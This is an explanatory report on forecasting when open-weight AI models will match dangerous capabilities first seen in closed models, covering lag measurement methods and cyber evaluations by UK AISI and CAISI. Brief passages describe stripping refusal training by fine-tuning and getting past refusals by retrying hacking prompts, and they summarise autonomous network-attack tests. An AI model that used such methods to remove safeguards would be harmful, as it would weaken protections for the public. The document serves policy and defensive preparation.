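# Closed AI models as early warning of what open models will soon be able to do

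## How a closed model can warn of what open models will do

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through machines the developer controls. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the weights of major models for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes them open-weight models, or open models. The most capable models at any given date (the frontier) have usually been closed, and open models have tended to reach the same level some months later.

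Closed models are useful as an early warning. If a closed model can break into computer networks or help a novice make a biological weapon, a model that anyone can download will probably be able to do the same before long. The people who defend networks or guard against epidemics can start preparing before that model is released.

"Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source". Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold its training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts. The difference matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

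### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but nobody can close an open model afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework is not hostile to openness, since Z.ai, which publishes the GLM series of open models, co-wrote it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but anyone more determined can find a copy that somebody else has kept. Flaws are hard to repair for the same reason. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

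Most of the protection around a closed model depends on users reaching it through the developer. The developer can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers with classifiers (programs that flag harmful content), ban accounts, reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It can't do any of this for a downloaded copy, which runs without its involvement.

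The main safeguard in the weights themselves is a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and it is weak. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got past refusals with even less effort. In its tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers only had to try again a few times.

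Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more lasting safeguard, because no one can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing documents in the prompt. The largest open models also take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which keeps out small-time attackers for a while. But one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for others to download.

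Open release also has large benefits, including for defenders, who can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems without sending sensitive data to anyone. But once a model with a dangerous capability is openly released, nobody can control who uses that capability, so people want to know in advance when that will happen.

### The forecast in four steps

The reasoning is an ordinary inference from past to future:

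1. A closed model shows a dangerous capability.
2. Open models have usually matched closed ones after some months.
3. So an open model will probably show the same capability by a certain date.
4. So preparation should start now.

Treating a closed model's result as the start of the countdown to open models with the same capability assumes that closed models get there first and that someone tests them thoroughly enough to notice. Test results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget testers use to try to draw out the most a model can do. If they fail to elicit a capability, nobody gets a warning, and users may discover it later.

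Relying on past experience assumes that a lag measured for one skill also holds for others. Estimates from 2026 range from 93 days to six or seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a December comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives the lower figure for general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives the higher one for hacking skills. Someone who applies the cyber figure to biology is guessing that the lag is similar there. AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else.

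Predicting when the open model will arrive also requires assuming that the lag will stay about the same and that some developer able to match the capability will choose to publish the weights. Either assumption could be wrong. Z.ai cited the risk of misuse with GLM-5.3, let vetted security partners test the model first, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Another developer might have published without waiting, or not published at all. Thieves could also get the capability earlier by stealing a closed model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

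The call to prepare now assumes that open release is what changes what an attacker can do, and that some defences are worth building even though the forecast may turn out to be a false alarm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the decision to withhold weights, separates three periods that the four steps treat as one: the lag between release dates, the time a particular actor takes to find a substitute, and the time until an attack or a protective measure is actually in use. The forecast date is therefore best read as the date when control over access ends. Misuse could begin earlier, because a criminal who can trick a closed model into ignoring its safeguards doesn't need to wait for an open one. The first serious attack could come much later, since criminals without the hardware or skill to use an open model may still be harmless months after its release.

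### How much time the warning leaves

A forecast date is of little use to defenders who hear about the capability the week before. How long they have depends on four dates, which an example with invented round numbers makes easier to follow:

| Event | Date in the invented example |
|---|---|
| The developer first has the capability in-house | 1 January |
| The public learns of it | 1 March |
| Defenders receive the finding, or access to the model | 1 April |
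| An open model matches the capability | 1 August |

Call the time from the first in-house appearance to the public showing the internal lead, I. Here it is two months. The release lag, L, runs from the public showing to the open match, five months. The sharing delay, S, runs from the first in-house appearance to the day defenders receive something they can work with, three months. The whole stretch from the developer's discovery to the open match is I + L, or seven months, and defenders miss the first S months of it. What remains is the warning time, W:

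W = I + L − S = 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 months

Let P be the preparation time, which is how long a given defence takes to put in place. The warning is long enough only if W ≥ P. If the defence takes six months, defenders who start on 1 April finish on 1 October, two months after the open model arrives.

A hospital's IT department can do very little with a headline saying that some model can write exploits (working code that uses a software flaw to break into a system). It needs to know which flaws the model can exploit, or to have a model that can look for them. This is why defenders in the example receive the finding a month after the public does, odd as that may look.

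The formula also shows where effort would help. Had the developer shared its finding after one month instead of three, W would have been six months, exactly enough. Sharing on the first day would have given seven months, the most that earlier sharing alone can achieve. A defence that takes a year would still be late, and only a longer lag or a faster defence could help. Any error in the estimate of L changes W by the same amount. If the true lag in the example were anywhere from three to seven months, the warning time would be anywhere from two to six. P depends on the defence, so the same finding can arrive in time for a software update but far too late for replacing old equipment.

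The last of the four dates is the day the weights come out, which may differ from the day the model launches. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart. Until the weights were out, Moonshot could still have monitored users or withdrawn the model.

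### Where the idea comes from

The theoretical case goes back to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who asked what follows from the falling price of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test; by 2021 it cost $5. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into f_h(i) computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. Hold performance fixed, and the investment needed to reach it shrinks, so more groups can afford it. This is the access effect. Hold the investment fixed, and the performance it buys goes up, which is the performance effect. (They credit the pair to Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, who in 2020 had described the same two effects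 for data.)

The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they have usually moved past a given level of capability by the time a smaller group reaches it. The largest developers will therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later. Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter summary of the paper, that the capability spreads even if the leaders restrict access to their models, because other developers train their own. It spreads faster when weights are published, since a group that can download a model doesn't need to train one.

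This is a reason to expect the pattern, and it supports the forecast better than a record of past lags alone would. It can't be used to estimate the lag in months, because the curves in the paper are purely conceptual. The paper also describes an exception that matters for biology. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small group could build a dangerous specialised tool with similarly little computation before any large closed model had shown that the capability was possible.

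Pilz and colleagues call the interval between a capability's discovery and its spread the critical period, and say that society's defences depend on its length. In their summary the period starts when a developer discovers the capability, but in their conclusion it starts when the developer discloses it. The time between those two moments is the sharing delay S. Developers control S more directly than any other part of the sum, so Pilz and colleagues ask governments to set up arrangements for leading developers to share what they find.

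*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what to do in the interval before open models catch up. It separates measures that change which capabilities exist and who can get them from adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does on the assumption that it will spread. The paper compares this to climate policy, where cutting emissions is separate from adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation can act at three points. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details (avoidance), make success less likely by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files (defence), and make a successful theft worth less by putting false documents on its servers (remedy).

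Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. Early information matters because it leaves more time for the steps after assessment. They cite two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. They also suggest using the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with widely available models. But they acknowledge that societies can be slow to act, as with measures against smoking, which took decades after the harm was widely understood. Preparation includes persuading people, paying for the work and coordinating between countries, and a lag of a few months is short compared with the time any of these takes.

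In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner named the interval an "adaptation buffer". She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Toner shares their worry about misuse but objects that they target a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching a fixed level keeps falling. She asks the reader to imagine nuclear weapons needing less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land were enough. Controls would have to become increasingly invasive and would work less and less well.

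So she would instead use the time to help infrastructure operators rework their security, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is an expert in neither field. Later open releases, which she favours within limits, can lengthen the buffer, and so can earlier forecasts. In her account the buffer starts once there is a clear forecast of a capability. That may be before any model has it, in which case S in the formula would be negative. She judged that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

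Toner's disagreement with nonproliferation is narrower than her title suggests. When she presses its advocates, she finds that many want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own position. She also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. One of her examples doesn't fit the idea of a single release date. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, with no new model to serve as a warning.

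Later writers asked who benefits from the extra time and who is harmed by it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that holding a model back has drawbacks, including that useful innovations reach people later and that outsiders cannot check the developer's claims. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) acknowledged that a six-month lag could give defenders time to prepare, but asked who counts as a defender.

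In July 2026, AISI wrote that the gap between closed and open models "provides a preparation time", a window for cyber defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. It put the gap at four to seven months and called the window short. It added that the figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that it had seen that April in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI said its findings underscored the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI-based defences. It did not estimate how long that work would take.

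## How the lag between closed and open models is measured

Measuring the release lag requires deciding when an open model is as capable as a closed one. Analysts do this by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or bugs to fix in real software. They can time how long open models take to reach a given score on one benchmark, or on an index that combines many. Estimates of the lag in general ability range from about two months to about ten. Much of that spread comes from which tests analysts use and what they count as a match.

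### Timing a single score

The threshold method takes four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, s.
2. Find the date when a closed model first scored s or higher.
3. Find the date when an open model first did.
4. Subtract the closed date from the open date. The result is L(s), the release lag at that score.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. On several benchmarks, it passed scores that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same scores. For each of those scores, L(s) is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

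One pair of models is weak evidence, so the measurement needs to be repeated. Seventeen benchmarks, with thresholds five percentage points apart on most of them, give about 110 data points. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of those thresholds counts, because the two release dates are the same each time.

The subtraction gives the right lag only if someone ran the benchmark on every model that might have passed it first. If an open model from March would have passed but nobody tested it, and the next open model on the leaderboard came out in June, the measured lag is three months too long. An untested closed model that would have passed earlier makes the lag too short. Someone therefore has to guess whether an untested model would have changed the result, and drop the doubtful cases. For the 17 benchmarks, an AI model (Claude Opus 4.7) made most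 of these guesses, and the people in charge overruled it only to include more data points.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. Scores at either end don't show which model is better, so comparing models from 2023 with models from 2026 requires linking different benchmarks.

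Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If enough students sat both exam A and exam B, their results reveal which exam is harder, and a student who took only A can then be placed on the same scale as one who took only B. With models in place of students, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

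score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not include release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

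Epoch AI maintains a version of this as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which now draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of correct answers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML (unusual machine-learning programming tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 140 to 150 points should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

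The threshold method also works on an index, with s in index points. In the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026, the first open model above GPT-5's 150 points was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and K2.6 on 20 April 2026, so L(150) is 8.4 months, the time during which only closed models had reached GPT-5's level. The closed frontier passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so L(151.6) is five months, which is how far K2.6 was behind the closed frontier when it came out. Either figure can accurately be called K2.6's lag.

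Small changes in the scores also move the dates. In the May scores, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which came out 13 days before K2.6, fell 0.06 points short of 150. By September, Epoch AI had new data and scored GLM-5.1 at 150.85, which shortens L(150) to eight months.

### Points and months

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. The closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's own estimate. Anyone who divides one by the other gets a different answer:

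8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, which means it has caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the average lag from four months to six.

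The other reason is that the frontier rises in jumps. Suppose the best closed model and the best open model both score 150, and then a new closed model scores 160. A day later, the open model is ten points behind but only one day behind in time. The gap in points stays the same until a better model is released, while the gap in time grows by a day every day. The figure of 14 points a year is the slope of a straight line through nearly two years of such jumps, so it may or may not match the rise over any particular five months. On 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch AI's window, K2.6 was 7.75 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Dividing that gap by 14 points a year gives a lag of 6.6 months, and counting back to the release of Gemini 3 Pro gives 6.3 months.

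To convert a gap in points into a warning time, we need to know how fast models were improving. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier rose by about six points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap would have meant 16 months.

### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open model. A forecast needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier. Nobody can measure that lag until open models reach that level.

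Today's forward-looking lag equals the backward-looking lag on the day open models match today's frontier. If that takes seven months, an analyst who measures the backward-looking lag on that day will get seven months. Using the current backward-looking lag as a forecast therefore assumes that it won't change in the meantime.

The lag may well change if open and closed models improve at different speeds. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows by how much, using data from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long they take skilled humans. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, which took closed models 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months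 and would take open models 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months, at their own pace. On these numbers, someone who used the backward-looking lag as a forecast would expect open models to catch up more than a month later than they would.

Measurements can also understate the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51 points, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was eight days old and scored 60. Nobody could yet measure the lag at that level, because no open model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November according to Raschka, scores above Fable 5 on a different index from the same firm. Unless another open model got there sooner, open models took 4.9 months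 to match Fable 5, compared with the 3.4 months measured in June.

Even if only backward-looking lags are used, the result depends on the day they are measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. No better open model followed in the next 29 days, so by 3 December it was 93 days behind. Raschka's figures for individual models on their release days (71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon's Ergo) leave out this growth in the lag between releases. Epoch AI's figure includes it because it is an average over every day of a period.

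There is a further trap for anyone who averages lags to make a forecast. The only gaps with a known length are those that have closed, and short gaps close first. In this invented example, an analyst looks at five capabilities at the end of month 12:

| Capability | First closed model | First open model | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 4 | 4 months |
| B | month 2 | month 5 | 3 months |
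| C | month 3 | month 8 | 5 months |
| D | month 4 | none yet | over 8 months |
| E | month 7 | none yet | over 5 months |

The average of the three known lags is four months, but D and E have already lasted longer than that. If D takes 11 months and E takes seven, the true average across all five will be six months.

Survival analysis also uses the unfinished cases, here D and E, without guessing how long they will eventually last. Medical researchers developed it for trials that end while some patients are still alive, so that only a minimum survival time is known for those patients. Applied to the table, the method calculates the share of gaps still open after each one closes. All five gaps lasted until month three, when B closed, leaving 80% open. Four lasted until month four, when one closed, leaving three quarters of 80%, or 60%. Three lasted until month five, when C closed, leaving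 two thirds of 60%, or 40%. An estimated two gaps in five therefore last longer than five months, and the estimated median lag is five months, compared with four if only the closed gaps are counted.

The method assumes that a gap still open will behave like the closed gaps that lasted at least as long. If D is still open because the newest capabilities take far more computing power to reproduce, this assumption is false and the estimate is still too short. Another way around the problem is to assign each gap to the day it closed and measure only how long the gaps now closing had been open. This allows a fair comparison between this year and last year, but the figure is still backward-looking.

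### Estimates for general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely: DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model of summer 2024.

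The May 2026 estimate of four months and 8 points is weak evidence that the gap has widened. Four months lies well inside the October interval, and Epoch AI had changed its procedure, averaging over score levels in October and over days in May. The narrower interval it gave in May, 7 to 11, applies to the points, not the months.

Averages of this kind mix public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, with private ones, whose owners keep them secret. Of the 17 benchmarks, nine are public and eight are private. In spring 2026, the backward-looking lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

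Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, concluded the opposite, that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. Writing in August for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they identified three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools). They chose separate benchmarks for each era and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that opened it. Open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which opened the early scaling era, until July 2024. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

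With three eras, there are only two ratios to support that rule, and one of them depends on which closed model is taken as the start of the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues start from Opus 4.5 because AI experts think of it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. Cloutier and colleagues' method also measures how long open models take to catch up with an era's first closed model, even though newer closed models have come out by then. The result is therefore closer to L(150) for GPT-5 than to the gap between the best open and best closed models on a given day.

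Their account of the reasoning era also differs from the threshold example. Both measure from o1-preview in September 2024, but on their four-benchmark composite R1 was still 12.1 points short in January 2025. They count the gap as closed only in May, when DeepSeek released an improved R1, so they get a lag of 8.5 months, while the threshold method gives 4.3.

Other indexes hardly make the history of the lag clearer. On the index yaroslavvb used, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, less than four weeks before R1 came out, and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. In Epoch AI's September scores, the closed frontier had passed V3's level only 3.5 months before V3 came out. yaroslavvb warns that an index built on today's hardest tests ranks the models of 2023 unreliably, since they all score near the bottom, and this may affect models from 2024 too. Claims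 that the lag is shrinking or growing therefore deserve little weight.

One extrapolation of such a trend has already been tested. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin didn't believe this result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm, where the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the leading open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

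### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is a good case for comparing methods, because several groups measured it. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026.

| Tests | Closed model that had reached its level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Benchmarks run by CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September scores | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |

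The open model and its release date are the same in every row. The lag doubles because the tests are different. (The CAISI row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

One likely cause is training towards public tests. A developer can generate practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's questions from the training data. Either one raises the model's score by more than its ability. CAISI's (2026) test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro matched the American models on three public maths competitions, scoring 96% or 97% on each. On PortBench,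 an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

DeepSeek may have reported its results selectively, though. A developer that trains honestly but reports only its best results would produce much the same contrast. The difference between public and private tests could also be partly due to their subjects. Among the 17 benchmarks, all three that test reasoning are private, so it's hard to tell whether open models do worse on them because the questions are secret or because they test reasoning. Some private tests have also leaked to developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI questions that testers sent through their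 services. Either would make closed models pass thresholds too early, so the lag measured on private tests would look too long. It is still reasonable to suspect that public tests understate the lag, as Epoch AI says of its own estimate.

The measured lag also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Many general indexes rely heavily on coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and practice material is plentiful. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, predicts that open models will have more trouble in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more often private, but says there is very little evidence yet because such work is hard to evaluate.

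Some figures compare countries rather than open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models over a similar period, partly because the best open models until mid-2024 were often from Meta, an American company. By late 2026, Raschka found, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

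Benchmark scores vary from run to run, and the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. This also gives an advantage to whichever side has more models tested. Suppose a model slightly below the threshold has a one in ten chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 65% if testers try ten such closed models, and 27% if they try three such open models. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, so the date recorded for closed models tends to be too early and the measured lag too long. Epoch AI's 5% rule biases the lag in the other direction, because it is lenient towards open models.

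Finally, an open model can perform worse in a test than its weights allow. Testers with private questions don't want to send them to the model's developer, so they often use an outside hosting company that promises not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes run open models with subtle faults, which would lengthen the measured lag, mostly on private tests. Faulty hosting can't explain all of the difference, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up, and still found a lag of eight months. The prompt can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

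For a defender who has to pick one number, overestimating the lag is worse than underestimating it. Planning for eight months when the lag is really four means being late, whereas the opposite error only means doing some work sooner than necessary. General figures also hide differences between skills. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number, such as a model's score on the ECI, can't capture everything the model can do. In their data, Claude models were better at repairing software than their overall scores predicted and worse at tasks involving images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. An open model could therefore be half a year behind overall but much closer, or much further behind, in the one skill that worries people.

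## The lag in dangerous capabilities

The best evidence on how far open models lag behind closed ones in a dangerous capability concerns cyberattacks. Testers can build an isolated, vulnerable network, tell a model to break in, and safely observe how far it gets. Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons, and much less is known about the lag there.

Most 2026 estimates of the cyber lag fall between four and seven months, well inside the range for general ability. The lag seems to be shorter for single hacking skills than for whole attacks, though some of that difference may come from how testers run the models.

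### Single hacking skills

The July 2026 study by AISI covers two open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out. The first part has 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking weak encryption, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI grades the tasks by who could normally do them: 18 suit someone technical with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

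GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models of four months earlier. It roughly matched them at all four levels of difficulty, including expert tasks. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro slightly lower, between Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5 of August 2025, which would put its lag at five months or more.

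AISI found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It has not published those tests in detail, but an American result also suggests a lag. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on two hacking benchmarks, where it scored 50.5% and 40%. Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older, scored 66.7% and 46.9%. K2 Thinking did beat Opus 4 by five points on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions.

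By mid-2026 this pattern had reversed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be at the level of a six-month-old closed model overall, but similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. In about seven months, hacking had gone from a relative weakness of open models to a relative strength. This is weak evidence of a trend, because only one model was tested each time, but it does show that adding a fixed correction to the general lag won't reliably predict the lag in cyber.

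An open model can also score far below the best closed models even when its backward-looking lag is short. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 41 flaws, with 16 milestones for each, and the score is the share of milestones reached. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Closed models had improved so much since February that GLM-5.2, which was four months behind, got well under half the top score.

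AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February, before those jumps, so the four-month lag measures only how quickly open models reached the February level. The capabilities that came after may be harder to match.

A study by the firm Lyptus Research measured the lag differently, using METR's time horizons. Ten professional security experts calibrated the study's estimates of how long each of its 291 tasks would take a skilled human. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. The length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019.

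The best open model in the study, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to *Import AI 452*, an earlier issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The doubling time for task length, which was measured separately, was also 5.7 months. Together, these figures imply that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

The cyber lag may well stay fairly close to the general one. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on how governments restrict hacking models, AISI took this as a sign that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, an open developer that catches up in those areas will also catch up in hacking, even if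 it doesn't intend to.

### Whole attacks

An intruder has to find a way through a network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes, often over many hours. AISI tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses leading from a first foothold to a final goal. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

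GLM-5.2 began very well. It needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It ended up about level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not even the best closed model of its time. AISI's four comparisons look like this:

| Test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
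| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |

The headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Closed models had passed V4-Pro's level on the range by September 2025, and possibly well before. GLM-5.2 matters more to defenders, because attackers will use whichever open model works best.

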